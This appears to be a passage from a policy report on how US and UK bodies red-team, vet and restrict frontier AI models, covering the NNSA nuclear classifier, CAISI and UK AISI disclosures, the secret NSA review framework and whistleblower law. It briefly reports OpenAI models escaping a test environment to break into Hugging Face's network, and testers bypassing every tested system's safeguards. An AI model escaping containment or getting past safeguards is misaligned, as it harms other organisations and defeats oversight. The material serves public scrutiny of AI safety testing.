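Anthropic turned to the National Nuclear Security Administration (NNSA), the part of the Energy Department that looks after the US nuclear stockpile. In April 2024 the NNSA began red-teaming Claude 3 Sonnet to see whether people could misuse it, for example to develop a weapon. It later tested Claude 3.5 Sonnet. Axios' *Anthropic, feds test whether AI will share sensitive nuke info* (2024) reports that Anthropic believed this testing was the first use of a frontier model in a Top Secret environment.

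After a year of these tests, the two sides began to build a classifier that separates worrying conversations about nuclear weapons from harmless ones about energy, medicine or policy. Anthropic described the process in August 2025:

1. Drawing on its red-teaming, the NNSA wrote a list of warning signs. It kept the list at a classification level that allowed Anthropic's team to read it.
2. Anthropic turned the list into a classifier that could check conversations in real time.
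3. The NNSA could not hand over its secrets, and Anthropic did not want to hand over its users' conversations. Anthropic therefore took example prompts from the NNSA and generated artificial ones from them, more than 300 in all, according to FedScoop's *Anthropic developing a new tool to detect concerning AI talk*.
4. The NNSA checked the classifier's labels on those prompts, Anthropic made corrections, and they repeated the cycle.

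In preliminary testing, the classifier caught 94.8% of the weapons prompts and wrongly flagged none of the harmless ones. It labeled 96.2% of all prompts correctly. These figures imply that nearly three-quarters of the prompts were about weapons, so if there were close to 300 in total, only about 80 were harmless. With a sample that small, the true rate of false alarms could still be almost 4%. That would be a serious problem in a service with millions of users, since almost none of them are trying to build a bomb.

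The classifier did raise false alarms once Anthropic ran it on real conversations, flagging some that were only about news from the Middle East. A second tool, which reviews flagged conversations together, identified these as harmless. The classifier also caught dangerous prompts from Anthropic's own red-teamers, who did not know that it was running. Anthropic gave no accuracy figure for real conversations and said only that the classifier monitored "a percentage" of them.

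Anthropic did not publish the list of warning signs, the test prompts or the findings of the NNSA's red-teaming. It wrote in its system card for Claude Opus 4 (May 2025) that it does not publish the results of the NNSA's tests, and that the agency gives even Anthropic only high-level metrics and guidance. The public therefore knows the filter's score but not how dangerous the model would be without the filter.

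This secrecy seems reasonable for tests about nuclear weapons. A detailed account of what Claude got right would help a weapons programme, and the public still benefited from the NNSA's knowledge through a safeguard on a commercial product. Anthropic also promised to share its approach with other labs through an industry body, the Frontier Model Forum. The same secrecy is harder to justify for tests that reveal less.

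### What CAISI tests and what it publishes

CAISI tests models for a wider range of dangers. It is part of the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), a Commerce Department agency, and was called the US AI Safety Institute until the Trump administration renamed it in June 2025. Labs take part voluntarily. OpenAI and Anthropic already had agreements with it when Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI signed new ones in May 2026, as announced in NIST's *CAISI Signs Agreements Regarding Frontier AI National Security Testing*. By then CAISI had completed more than 40 evaluations, some of them on unreleased models.

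CAISI studies versions of the models with reduced or no safeguards and can test them in classified environments, according to Nextgov/FCW's *Commerce AI center will evaluate Google Deepmind, Microsoft and xAI models*. A model with its usual safeguards might refuse to write a cyberattack that it is able to write. Testers remove the safeguards to measure that ability, because someone who steals the model or gets around its refusals could exploit it.

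CAISI can draw on secret knowledge from TRAINS (Testing Risks of AI for National Security), an interagency group it chairs. NIST's *U.S. AI Safety Institute Establishes New U.S. Government Taskforce* lists the founding members from November 2024: the Pentagon, including the National Security Agency (NSA); the Energy Department and ten of its laboratories; the Department of Homeland Security; and the National Institutes of Health. The group develops tests and runs joint red-teaming exercises for nuclear, biological, conventional military and other risks. By May 2026, more than ten agencies were taking part.

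Most of CAISI's evaluations have not led to a public report. Its report on the Chinese model DeepSeek V4 Pro shows how much it can publish when it chooses to. CAISI (2026) compared the model with three named American models on nine benchmarks, covering areas including hacking, software and science, and published every model's scores. It also explained its statistical method, which estimates one overall ability for each model and in which the probability that a model solves a task depends on the gap between its ability and the task's difficulty.

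The report corrected DeepSeek's own account. By DeepSeek's figures, its model was about as capable as American ones released two months earlier, but CAISI's tests put it about eight months behind. Some of those tests used questions that CAISI did not release. CAISI chose its benchmarks before seeing the results, so it could not pick the ones on which DeepSeek did badly.

When US agencies test an American model, the public usually hears about it from the lab. Anthropic's Claude Opus 4 system card says that the US and UK institutes tested the model for weapons, hacking and autonomy risks before release, but it gives none of their scores. OpenAI gave more detail in September 2025, when it wrote that CAISI had found two security flaws in ChatGPT Agent, a product that operates a computer for its user. An attacker who combined the flaws with another technique could take over a session about half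 the time. OpenAI fixed them within one business day.

That disclosure was useful, but it concerned a problem the company had already solved. A lab has less reason to publish the results of a government test that found a danger the lab could not fix. The US government can publish results itself, even when it tests an American model before release. In late 2024 the American and British institutes released joint reports that named Claude 3.5 Sonnet and OpenAI's o1 and gave their test results.

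### The reported order to stop publishing

CAISI became less open in 2026. It announced the agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI on 5 May, but by 11 May the web page showed only an error message, according to Reuters' *Microsoft, Google, xAI security test details deleted from US government website* (2026). Axios' *AI executive action stalled by infighting* (2026) quotes a source who said CAISI's staff had to take the page down without explanation. Another source described a struggle over whether the Commerce Department or the national security agencies should run advanced AI testing.

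On 9 June Amrith Ramkumar of *The Wall Street Journal* reported, citing unnamed sources, that Trump administration officials, including National Cyber Director Sean Cairncross, had told CAISI to pause public reports on its model reviews. Gizmodo's *White House Defangs AI-Testing Unit at the Worst Possible Time* summarises the story. The pause was to last while the government carried out President Trump's executive order of 2 June, which asked agencies other than CAISI to set up a "classified benchmarking process". CAISI would keep testing models and sharing results within the government.

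The White House neither confirmed nor denied the instruction. Its spokeswoman, Liz Huston, told the *Journal* only that many agencies were contributing to the president's AI agenda. On 30 June Senator Ted Budd, a Republican, asked Cairncross and another White House official to let CAISI publish its research "to the extent possible". He accepted that the NSA should have a role in testing, but argued that CAISI's public reports had helped American businesses avoid insecure Chinese models (Office of Senator Ted Budd, *Budd Calls for CAISI to Resume Publishing Research on Frontier AI Models*, 2026). Neither official appears to have replied publicly.

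CAISI did publish another evaluation on 23 July, with the UK AI Security Institute (UK AISI). It was also about a Chinese model, Kimi K3, but it revealed much less than the DeepSeek report about the American models used for comparison (UK AISI / CAISI, 2026).

| | DeepSeek V4 Pro report, May 2026 | Kimi K3 report, July 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Tests | Nine benchmarks in five fields | One hacking benchmark and one simulated company network |
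| American models | GPT-5.5, GPT-5.4 mini and Claude Opus 4.6, each with its own scores | The "most cyber-capable" US models, unnamed and averaged |
| Example result | On hacking challenges, an estimated 32% for DeepSeek, 46% for Claude and 71% for GPT-5.5 | In a 32-step attack, Kimi reached step 17 on average and the US models 28.5 |

*China's Kimi K3 well behind US rivals in cyberattack ability, study shows* (Shen, 2026) reports that Kimi scored 32.2% on the hacking benchmark, while the American models averaged 76.2%. Readers can use the average to compare the two countries, but not to judge a particular American lab. The two institutes did not say why they left out the names. The June instruction is an obvious possible reason, but the labs may also have asked for anonymity because the testers had switched off their models' safeguards.

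By November, the Associated Press had reported that the centre had no permanent leader and "has stopped publishing its research" (ABC News, *Staff at the US center for AI safety are reporting*, 2026). Its director, Chris Fall, had left after three months, and NIST's director was filling in, according to SC Media's *Head of federal AI testing lab resigns after three months*. The centre had also become the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence, or CAISSI. According to PBS News' *AP sources* (2026), officials had asked its staff to report informally to a White House office. That arrangement makes it harder for the centre to insist on publishing what the White House would prefer to keep quiet.

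The centre seems to have stopped publishing results for named American models, but the claim that it has stopped publishing altogether is slightly too strong. Besides the Kimi report and its work on DualChem, it released draft guidance on how to test models, NIST's *Towards Best Practices for Evaluating SI-Driven Uplift* (2026), on 24 November and asked for public comments by 22 February. "Uplift" is the extra help an AI system gives a user with a task.

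Security concerns are a reasonable basis for some of this secrecy, but they justify withholding particular methods and recently discovered flaws much better than withholding the names of the models. The *Journal* linked the instruction to growing fear that models such as Anthropic's Claude Mythos could help with cyberattacks or biological weapons, and attackers could use a detailed ranking to decide which model is most worth stealing. But labs already advertise their models' abilities, including in hacking, so withholding CAISI's scores does little to hinder attackers, and it deprives the public of a way to check the labs' claims.

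### The Mythos tests on classified systems

At a Senate banking hearing two days after the *Journal*'s story, Senator Mark Warner disclosed a secret test. Citing General Joshua Rudd, who heads both the NSA and US Cyber Command, he said that Mythos "broke into almost all of our classified systems" within hours. Warner regularly receives classified briefings as the senior Democrat on the Senate Intelligence Committee.

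On 23 June an unnamed US official gave the Associated Press a more cautious account, reported in *Anthropic’s Mythos model found vulnerabilities in classified US government systems, official says* (Finley, 2026). The official said that Anthropic and US intelligence agencies had tested the model together through Project Glasswing, the company's programme for using Mythos to find and fix weaknesses in important software. According to the official, Mythos had identified "certain vulnerabilities" within hours, but this did not mean it had been able to exploit them in that time. The NSA and Anthropic declined to comment.

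The accounts agree that Mythos quickly found serious weaknesses in highly sensitive systems, but they differ on whether it got in. Finding a flaw in software doesn't guarantee access, because the flaw can be hard to exploit if other defences are working. The accounts also differ on scale, since Warner spoke of almost all classified systems and the official gave no proportion.

The official's version is probably closer to what happened in those first hours. The official distinguished finding flaws from exploiting them, which people often confuse when they describe hacking, while Warner was making a short remark about what someone else had told him. But the official may have wanted to calm the public, and did not rule out that Mythos exploited the flaws later. It is also unclear from either account how much access the testers gave the model at the start. Attackers cannot reach an air-gapped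 network from the internet, so a test that began inside one would be weak evidence of whether an outsider could break in.

The government has a strong reason to classify the details, since a list of flaws in classified networks would be extremely useful to a foreign spy. It could probably still disclose whether the model only found flaws or also exploited them, and whether it started inside the networks. Without those facts, the public has to choose between a senator's frightening statement and a milder one from an anonymous source.

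### How the UK institute publishes its results

Far more detail about Mythos's hacking ability has come from Britain. UK AISI is also a government body and works with its country's security agencies, but it ran its published tests on simulated networks, whose flaws don't belong to any real system. UK AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities* names the model and concludes that it improved on earlier ones, particularly at attacks that take many steps.

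The institute also published scores for OpenAI's GPT-5.5. On its hardest set of hacking tasks, GPT-5.5 succeeded 71.4% of the time and Mythos 68.6%, according to Digital Today. GPT-5.5 also completed the 32-step network attack, which takes a human expert about 20 hours, in two of ten attempts. No model succeeded in a second simulated attack, on industrial control systems.

UK AISI's May 2024 update, *Advanced AI evaluations at AISI*, identified models only by colours such as Red and Purple, so readers could compare them but could not hold any one lab responsible. Its later *Frontier AI Trends Report* drew on two years of testing and found that people could still bypass the safeguards of every system the institute had tested, according to the UK government's *Inaugural report pioneered by AI Security Institute gives clearest picture yet*. By 2026 the institute was routinely naming models,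 including the Chinese models GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4 Pro.

UK AISI still decides what to release. It has said since 2024 that it publishes only a selection of its results and holds back commercially sensitive and national security information. Outsiders cannot tell how many worrying results it withholds. What it discloses also seems to depend on its partners. Earlier in 2026, it named GPT-5.5 and Mythos when it published their scores, but its joint report with CAISI on Kimi K3 that July did not name the American models.

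## Can the public learn the rules by which the government vets new models?

The public can learn only some of the rules. The executive order that created the US vetting process is public, but the tests are classified, and the White House has refused to release the seven-page framework that explains how companies take part. News reports in December 2026 also described official requests to pause research, and no published rule covers such requests.

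### What the executive order provides

President Trump signed Executive Order 14409, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security*, on 2 June 2026. It directs the NSA and other agencies to develop a "classified benchmarking process" for models' "advanced cyber capabilities", largely their skill at hacking. The process also sets a threshold above which a model becomes a "covered frontier model". The NSA's director decides which models have crossed it, after consulting other officials. The order does not mention biological weapons or loss of control, two dangers that labs commonly test for.

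The order also told officials to design a voluntary framework within 60 days. Under it, a developer can ask whether its model is covered, give the government access to it for up to 30 days, and help officials choose "trusted partners", such as operators of critical infrastructure, to get the model early. Under the order's text, the 30 days come before the release to trusted partners, so the public could wait longer, though news reports often describe the period as a wait before public release. An earlier version of the order would have allowed 90 days, according to the law firm Taft's *President Trump Signs Executive Order Seeking Government Review of AI Models*.

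This part of the order does not authorise a mandatory licence. The order expressly classifies only the benchmarking, and it neither makes the framework secret nor requires anyone to publish it.

Labs' cooperation with the government that same month was not entirely voluntary. On 12 June the Commerce Department used export controls to order Anthropic to cut off foreign nationals from two models, Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5. Anthropic had 90 minutes to comply, according to the *Memorandum of Points and Authorities in Support of Plaintiff's Motion* (2026), which the nonprofit Protect Democracy filed in its later lawsuit to obtain the framework. Anthropic could not check its users' nationality, so it disabled both models for everyone. The department lifted the controls on 30 June. OpenAI, meanwhile, limited its GPT-5.6 model to partners at the government's request.

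A lab can therefore decline a review under the order, but it knows the government has another way to stop its product. A source told Axios that the framework relies on companies wanting to be in the government's "good graces" (*What Trump's AI framework means for China*, 2026).

### The framework that only companies saw

Officials finished the framework by their 1 August deadline, a White House official said. On 4 August, White House staff went over it with companies including OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Nvidia. Several of the largest companies had not seen the details before then, according to Semafor's *White House silent on public release of its AI framework*. Those present agreed to the arrangement, Nolan (2026) reported in *Washington is keeping its AI rulebook private. Smaller AI labs aren't happy*.

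The White House did not plan to let anyone else read it. An unnamed official told Axios that materials being unclassified "doesn't mean we are going to broadcast them to everyone", a remark that Protect Democracy quoted in court.

People briefed on the meetings described some of the framework's contents to Axios' *Scoop* (2026). The framework covers closed models that are "state-of-the-art" and pose national security risks, but it doesn't clearly define either condition. It excludes open models, whose weights anyone can download, though Mitchell (2026) reports in *SCOOP* that officials told industry they were considering extending it to them. During the review, the model stays in a high-security environment, detailed logs record who uses it, and the company limits its own employees' access.

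The limit on employees could be an important safety rule, because models can do harm before release. In July, OpenAI models escaped a test environment and broke into the network of another AI company, Hugging Face. But outsiders cannot tell how strict the limit is or whether anyone checks that companies follow it.

Lawmakers wanted different remedies. On 3 August five Democratic senators, including Adam Schiff and Mark Warner, sent the administration nine questions about its standards, its legal authority and a company's right to appeal. They accepted that the government might have had good reasons to intervene in June, but complained that nobody could predict when it would do so again, which might push customers towards Chinese models (letter published by Senator Schiff's office, 2026). They asked for an unclassified reply, with a classified annex if necessary. Representative Lori Trahan,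 a sponsor of the FRONTIER Act, wanted a civilian agency to run the reviews. Senator Jim Banks, a Republican, asked the Treasury to consider ways for the government to see more of the labs' unreleased models (Senator Banks's office, *Sen. Banks Recommends Oversight of Unreleased AI Models*, 2026), though the public would not necessarily learn anything as a result.

In a September letter released by Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI, 2026), 28 organisations, from the conservative Americans for Prosperity to the progressive Public Citizen, asked Trump to publish the framework. They conceded that some parts might need to stay secret, but wanted to see the standards, requirements and structure. They also warned that sharing the rules only with the largest labs would disadvantage smaller ones. Companies need to read the framework before they can sensibly decide whether to join it.

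### Protect Democracy's lawsuit

Protect Democracy requested the text under FOIA on 7 August and sued four federal bodies on 1 September. It also asked about the legal basis for the process, the participating companies, and GOLD EAGLE, a government clearinghouse for software flaws that AI helps find.

The White House science office soon released 132 pages. Gary Marcus, a scientist and frequent critic of the AI industry, posted some of them. The office had redacted nearly all the text, so the pages revealed almost nothing except that two senior technology officials had taken part in the discussions (Marcus, 2026, *Secret US AI evaluation framework has been partly revealed*).

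The two sides then reached an agreement in September, but the administration still declined to produce the key documents, according to The Information's *Trump Administration Refuses to Release Information on AI Testing Framework*. In a letter of 30 October, the government said it was withholding all 30 records it had found, totalling 60 pages. Bot Mutiny's *White House Withholds All 30 AI Framework Records* (2026) summarises the accompanying index, which describes each record without revealing its contents.

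The index lists the framework as a seven-page Word document dated 31 July. The government gave three grounds for withholding it, and each raises doubts:

- **Classification.** FOIA exempts properly classified records, but in August a White House official had spoken of the material as unclassified. Perhaps the official was wrong, or only part of the document was secret. Officials may also have classified it later. The rules allow this even after a FOIA request, but only document by document and with a senior official's involvement. If the text was already classified on 4 August, company staff needed clearances to read it.
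- **A 2015 law on sharing cybersecurity information.** This law protects information about threats and defences that companies give the government. It is hard to see how it covers rules that the government wrote itself.
- **Internal deliberations and presidential communications.** Courts do not usually let an agency withhold a final policy as part of its deliberations, and the White House has shown this one to outsiders. The privilege for presidential communications is a stronger argument because it can cover final documents.

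The government has a better case for withholding the names of the trusted partners. The names appear in 28 records, mostly emails to labs, and officials say they come from confidential customer lists. This suggests that labs submit customers' names and officials clear some of them for early access.

The government identified only one record on legal authority, a draft of the executive order from May, and withheld that too. No court appeared to have ruled on any of these claims by early November.

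### The cryptography findings

The findings announced in December raise a different problem, because the labs themselves are withholding the information. On 5 December, Anthropic and OpenAI (2026) disclosed that, while testing unreleased models, each had separately found weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet. They told the US government first and consulted it closely on "what to disclose and when". They named no algorithms, but said the weaknesses pose no immediate threat to the public and do not affect the newer "post-quantum" standards, which rely on different mathematics. The labs have restricted access to the findings and will not publish their methods or the exact dates of discovery, according to The Rupture Brief's *Anthropic and OpenAI Say the Encryption Flaws Their Models Found Have Always* (2026).

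Nothing public suggests that an official classified these findings. The labs were testing their own models, and the government ordinarily cannot classify results it does not own or control. But an NSA analysis of the same weaknesses could be classified, and cleared lab staff who read it could not repeat what they learned.

The secrecy has left the public with two official descriptions that are hard to compare. On 2 December three federal bodies, including the NSA, found no immediate and widespread threat. In its own notice that day, the NSA called the discoveries "a significant threat to cryptographic systems protecting sensitive information". Both could be true if the weakness is serious but nobody can exploit it yet, but outsiders lack the facts to check this.

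*The NSA's secret scramble to slow down AI* (VandeHei, 2026), an Axios article published on 6 December, describes what had happened in private since the summer. Anthropic, OpenAI and, to a lesser extent, Google told the NSA and CAISI that they were making unexpectedly fast progress on mathematics that could help break encryption. The labs had not broken it, but thought they plausibly could with enough computing power. The administration asked them to pause the work, partly because intelligence officials feared that China might steal it.

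VandeHei also reports that the NSA examines unreleased models more thoroughly than the public knew, and that the administration has "rejected or pulled back several models". He compares this to "a secret regulatory regime", though he thinks the government's approach is smart. The article doesn't name the models or its sources, so its claim about rejections calls for some caution, but the restrictions on Anthropic and OpenAI in June make the claim believable. The order authorises no licensing, so the legal meaning of a "rejection" is unclear, and a lab may simply have agreed to wait.

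A Reuters report the same day, *NSA Weighs Security Clearances for AI Code-Breaking* (Faisal, 2026), went further, saying that all three companies had paused their cryptography research at the NSA's request and that the agency was considering sweeping restrictions. The NSA might require clearances for people in the AI industry who do sensitive code-breaking work, demand a first look at significant findings, and limit what commercial users can do with AI in this field. A clearance would not make a lab's own discovery classified, but results that cleared researchers reached using secret NSA information could be classified, and the labs would then no longer be free to decide whether to publish them.

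| What the public cannot see | Who is withholding it | Basis |
|---|---|---|
| The hacking tests and the threshold for a covered model | The NSA and other agencies | Classification, as the executive order directs |
| The framework's text | The White House | A policy choice in August, then claims of classification and other FOIA exemptions in October |
| The names of trusted partners | The White House | Claims of classification and business confidentiality |
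| The weak algorithms and the methods that exposed them | Anthropic and OpenAI | Their own decision, after consulting officials |
| The results that paused research might have produced | Google, OpenAI and Anthropic | A government request, with no published order |

The request to pause research also falls outside the framework as the order describes it. The order covers access to models shortly before release and contains nothing about stopping research.

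The NSA has handled vetting more openly before. In 1978 it had a secrecy order placed on a university researcher's patent application for an encryption device, but the government withdrew the order after protests. Three years later, a study group that included an NSA representative recommended that researchers voluntarily send cryptography papers to the agency before publication. The group published its proposal, so researchers could read and debate the terms.

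### Which rules could the government publish?

The case for keeping the tests secret is strong, since published hacking tasks could end up in models' training data and might reveal techniques that the NSA itself uses. Keeping the exact threshold secret is more debatable. A lab could aim just below a published threshold, but the labs most able to do that may already learn it through the reviews.

Unrepaired flaws also justify some delay. Organisations need years to replace encryption across their systems, and Anthropic and OpenAI do not expect to finish replacing their own until the first half of 2027. If they named the weak algorithms now, they would show hostile code-breakers where to look. Withholding the names also harms defenders less than it would with an ordinary software flaw, because the remedy is to adopt the post-quantum standards in any case. But it does leave Bitcoin owners, for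 example, unable to tell whether the weaknesses affect the elliptic-curve mathematics behind their signatures.

These arguments do not justify hiding the procedure. Attackers would gain very little from knowing which official makes a decision, how a company can appeal or what qualifies a business as a trusted partner. Publishing it would help companies and the public notice if officials treated one lab more harshly than another. Unequal treatment is a reasonable concern after the Pentagon's dispute with Anthropic, especially now that CAISI's reports on named American models seem to have stopped.

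An administration could revise public rules as easily as secret ones, so publishing them need not make it harder to adapt as models change quickly. If the seven pages also contain sensitive security arrangements, officials could redact those lines.

The government has published rules of this kind before. For years it kept secret the details of the Vulnerabilities Equities Process, which it uses to decide whether to disclose software flaws. The Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital rights group, sued and obtained a redacted copy of the policy. In 2017 the White House published a full charter that named the participating agencies and the factors they weigh, but decisions about individual flaws stayed secret.

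Labs could also say more without waiting for the White House. Google announced in July that it had given the government early access to its 3.5 Flash Cyber model, as Forlini (2026) reported in *'Baffling': White House won't publicly release AI model evaluation framework*. Other labs could state in each system card whether the government reviewed the model, for how long, and whether it asked for changes. The order calls for nondisclosure terms as conditions on the government's access to a model. Because the framework is unpublished, the public can't tell whether those terms also restrict what labs may say.

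Mingyan Liu's *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* (Federation of American Scientists, 2026) proposes changes that would leave the tests classified. Liu objects that the NSA's director has power over both the standard and the decision on whether a model meets it, with no outside expert to catch mistakes. She suggests that the Pentagon appoint federally funded research centres, such as MIT Lincoln Laboratory, to assess the evaluation standards. These centres already have secure facilities and do not depend on money from AI developers. Cleared agencies would still make the final decision.

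Review by the centres would probably catch technical errors, but it would be a weaker check on the government's motives, because the centres work under Pentagon contracts and the NSA is part of the Pentagon. The public would also have to trust assessments it could not read.

Liu's other proposal would help the public more directly. After consulting the NSA and the federal cybersecurity agency, NIST would publish criteria for trusted partners based on what an organisation does. It could do this without naming any partner or revealing a lab's customers. A hospital network or small utility could then see whether it might qualify for early access, and a rejected applicant would have a standard to cite. Neither proposal would cover requests made outside the order, such as the one to pause cryptography research.

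## How can an employee with a clearance report a danger?

When the tests, the rules and the contracts are secret, a lab's cleared employees may be the only people outside the government who can notice a danger. They can lawfully take classified concerns to an inspector general, and some of those concerns can go on to Congress. Several laws forbid punishing them for reporting. But the protection is much weaker when the customer is an intelligence agency, and courts will rarely restore a clearance that an official has revoked. The laws are also better suited to reports of crime or waste than to reports of something dangerous but legal, which is what a safety researcher is most likely to worry about.

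### The channel for intelligence work

Federal employees have had a legal right to give information to Congress since 1912. The only exception is classified information, for which Congress created a separate procedure, according to a statement by the Government Accountability Project, a whistleblower group, in the Senate Judiciary Committee's *ICYMI* (2026). The Intelligence Community Whistleblower Protection Act of 1998 established that procedure. The 1912 right does not cover lab staff because they are not federal employees, but employees of intelligence contractors can use the 1998 procedure.

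It applies only to an "urgent concern". This usually means a serious or flagrant problem, abuse, breach of law or deficiency in the funding, administration or operation of an intelligence activity. Lying to Congress about such an activity also counts, as does punishing someone for reporting an urgent concern. A difference of opinion about public policy does not. The procedure has four steps:

1. The employee takes the complaint to an inspector general.
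2. The inspector general has 14 days to decide whether it appears credible.
3. If it does, the inspector general sends it to the head of the agency, who has seven days to forward it to the House and Senate intelligence committees.
4. If the inspector general does not find it credible, or passes on an inaccurate version, the employee may contact the committees directly, but must first give notice and follow official instructions on how to do so securely.

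The 1998 act set out a process for reporting but did not protect the people who used it, as the Congressional Research Service's *Intelligence Community Whistleblower Protections* explains. President Obama's Presidential Policy Directive 19 of October 2012 was the first general ban on reprisals against intelligence employees who use these channels, and Congress wrote similar rules into law in 2014. Contractors' staff gained protection only in January 2018, when Congress amended the rules to close what the report's 2019 edition calls "perceived gaps" in their protection.

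The main ban on reprisals is now section 3234 of title 50 of the U.S. Code. Under it, an employee of an intelligence contractor may report a breach of federal law, gross mismanagement, gross waste, abuse of authority, or a "substantial and specific danger to public health or safety". The permitted recipients include the Director of National Intelligence, who oversees the intelligence agencies, the head of the contracting agency, inspectors general and the intelligence committees. For agency employees, the U.S. Code (2019) prohibited only actual reprisals, but Congress has since strengthened the section, which as of May 2026 also prohibits threats of reprisal.

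Enforcement is the weak part, because Congress left it mostly to the president and gave employees no general right to sue over a dismissal. An employee who has completed the agency's own process can ask a panel of three inspectors general to review the case, but the panel can only recommend a remedy.

### The channel for other government work

A lab employee who works for a military customer outside the intelligence agencies has much better legal protection. Section 4701 of title 10 of the U.S. Code forbids Pentagon contractors to dismiss, demote or otherwise discriminate against employees for reporting roughly the same kinds of wrongdoing and danger. Employees may report to any member of Congress, an inspector general, the Government Accountability Office (Congress's auditor), the Pentagon officials who manage the contract, law enforcement, a court, or a manager at their own company responsible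 for handling misconduct.

An employee who suffers a reprisal has three years to complain to the inspector general, who normally has 180 days to investigate. The agency head then has 30 days to decide whether to order a remedy, such as reinstatement with back pay. If the agency head refuses, or if 210 days pass without an order, the employee can sue the company and ask for a jury. No employment contract can waive these rights.

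The section excludes intelligence agencies, even those inside the Pentagon. It also excludes reports by an intelligence contractor's employee about an intelligence agency's activities, or about anything the employee discovered while serving such an agency. Zuckerman Law's *Whistleblower Protection Law for Employees of Government Contractors and Grantees* lists the Defense Intelligence Agency and the National Geospatial-Intelligence Agency among the agencies the contractor laws don't cover. An engineer punished for reporting a flaw could therefore take the case to a jury if they found it while helping a command with logistics, but not if they found it while serving the NSA.

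A similar law, section 4712 of title 41, protects employees of civilian agencies' contractors and grantees. It has the same intelligence exception, according to *Scope of subpart* in the Federal Acquisition Regulation, the government's purchasing rules. The law may not protect staff who work with CAISI on model testing, because a voluntary testing agreement may not count as a contract or a grant.

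The civilian law also gives no one a new right to disclose classified information, according to a summary accompanying the text of the U.S. Code. The Pentagon law contains no such sentence, and it does not require a disclosure to be "lawful". An employee could therefore argue that the Pentagon law protects their job even if they broke secrecy rules by telling a member of Congress. Relying on this argument would be unwise, since the government could still prosecute the employee or revoke their clearance.

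### Why courts rarely review a lost clearance

An agency can punish a contractor's employee without having them fired, by suspending or revoking their clearance. The company may then have no classified work it can lawfully give them.

The leading case on review of clearance decisions is *Department of the Navy v. Egan* (1988). Thomas Egan lost his job at a submarine base after the Navy denied him a clearance because of his criminal convictions and a past drinking problem. The Supreme Court held, five to three, that the board that hears federal employees' appeals could not review the substance of that decision. The Court reasoned that a clearance is a prediction about whether someone will keep secrets, that the president's constitutional powers include making such predictions, and that nobody has a right to a clearance. Lower courts have applied the same reasoning to lawsuits. They sometimes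 hear constitutional claims, and *Egan* suggested that Congress could authorize more review, but a judge will not normally decide whether an employee was trustworthy.

Congress has only partly protected employees from losing a clearance for reporting a danger. Section 3341(j) of title 50, which grew out of Obama's directive, forbids officials to revoke a clearance in reprisal for a lawful disclosure to an agency head, to an inspector general, or to Congress through the 1998 procedure. It applies outside the intelligence agencies too. The employee can appeal within the agency and then to the panel of inspectors general. But the section creates no right to go to court, and as enacted in 2014 it required agencies to give "the utmost deference" to their own assessment of the security threat.

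The contractor law does not fill this gap. It bans a company from retaliating at a Pentagon official's request, unless the request is a "nondiscretionary directive" that the official has authority to give. A company could plausibly argue that it had to remove an employee from a classified project once the government revoked the employee's clearance.

### What SB 53 adds

California's SB 53 protects whistleblowers at AI labs. Its strongest protections are for "covered employees", who are responsible for assessing, managing or addressing the risk of critical safety incidents. They may report that a developer's activities pose a "specific and substantial danger" resulting from a catastrophic risk, even if nobody has broken the law. They may report this to the state's attorney general, "a federal authority", a supervisor, or another covered employee with authority to deal with the problem.

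If an employee shows that the report contributed to a punishment, the company must prove by clear and convincing evidence that it would have imposed the punishment without the report. This rule matters because motives are hard to prove. *Congress Can Get AI Whistleblower Protection Right On Its First Try* (Sayidali, Ganz and Koch, 2026) describes how OpenAI fired a safety executive in January 2026, within weeks of her objecting to a product launch, and how the two sides dispute the reason. A court can also order a company to stop a reprisal while the case continues, and that order stays in force during an appeal.

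Large developers must also run an internal channel that lets covered employees report concerns anonymously. The company must give the person who raised a concern monthly updates, and share the reports and its responses with officers and directors every quarter.

LawAI's *Whistleblower Protections in SB 53* finds several weaknesses in the law. SB 53 defines a covered employee so vaguely that the term could include most safety staff or only a small team. It excludes contractors, although labs often hire them to test models. The state can fine a company only $10,000 for retaliation, a hundredth of the maximum for other breaches of the act. The threshold for a catastrophic risk is also far higher than the threshold of harm in New York's whistleblower law, which covers significant harm to one person.

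For classified work, the act's most useful provision is its protection for reports to "a federal authority", which includes an inspector general. A covered employee could therefore report classified facts to a cleared recipient and keep the protection of state law. But the act's exceptions for lawful federal activity and conflicting federal contracts could remove that protection where the customer approved the dangerous practice.

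### The European directive

The EU's whistleblower directive of 2019 is broader in one respect. It protects people who go public if the authorities have failed to act on their report, or if they reasonably believe the public is in imminent danger. Since August 2026 it has covered breaches of the EU AI Act. But the directive does not affect national laws on classified information or each member state's responsibility for its own security. The AI Act also excludes purely military systems, so an employee who worked on one would usually have no breach of that act to report.

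### Would the federal bill protect a classified disclosure?

In 2024 OpenAI researcher Daniel Kokotajlo risked nearly $2 million in equity by refusing to sign a lifelong promise not to criticise the company. OpenAI backed down after press coverage. Sayidali and colleagues use the case to argue that Congress should protect AI workers before a disaster happens.

The main proposal is the U.S. Senate's *AI Whistleblower Protection Act*, which the Republican Chuck Grassley introduced with senators from both parties. It would protect current and former employees and independent contractors who report breaches of federal law, security lapses that might let someone steal advanced AI, or any "failure to appropriately respond" to a substantial and specific danger to public safety, public health or national security. Someone who suffered a reprisal could complain to the Labor Department, and could sue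 if there was no final decision after 180 days. A successful claimant would get reinstatement and double back pay.

The bill protects a "lawful act" of giving information to a regulator, the Attorney General, a law enforcement agency, any member or committee of Congress, or someone with the right authority inside the company. It doesn't specify a channel for classified information, and whether disclosing such information would count as a lawful act depends on who receives it.

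- **A cleared official with a need to know.** The disclosure is lawful, so the bill would protect it. An inspector general would probably qualify as law enforcement or a regulator, though the bill does not mention inspectors general.
- **An uncleared official.** Giving this person classified details breaks the secrecy rules and possibly criminal law. The act is not lawful, so the bill would not protect it.
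- **A member of Congress.** Members do not need a clearance, because they have access by virtue of their office. But presidents have long maintained that the executive branch decides which classified information they receive, and Congress has never fully accepted this. A briefing for an intelligence committee through the 1998 procedure would be lawful. Telling a member with no relevant committee seat might not be, even though the bill says "any Member".

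Under the bill, an employee needs only a reasonable belief that they are reporting a danger or violation, but a reasonable belief that the disclosure is lawful is not enough. An employee who gave a senator's office a summary they sincerely thought was unclassified could lose protection if an agency later showed that it was classified.

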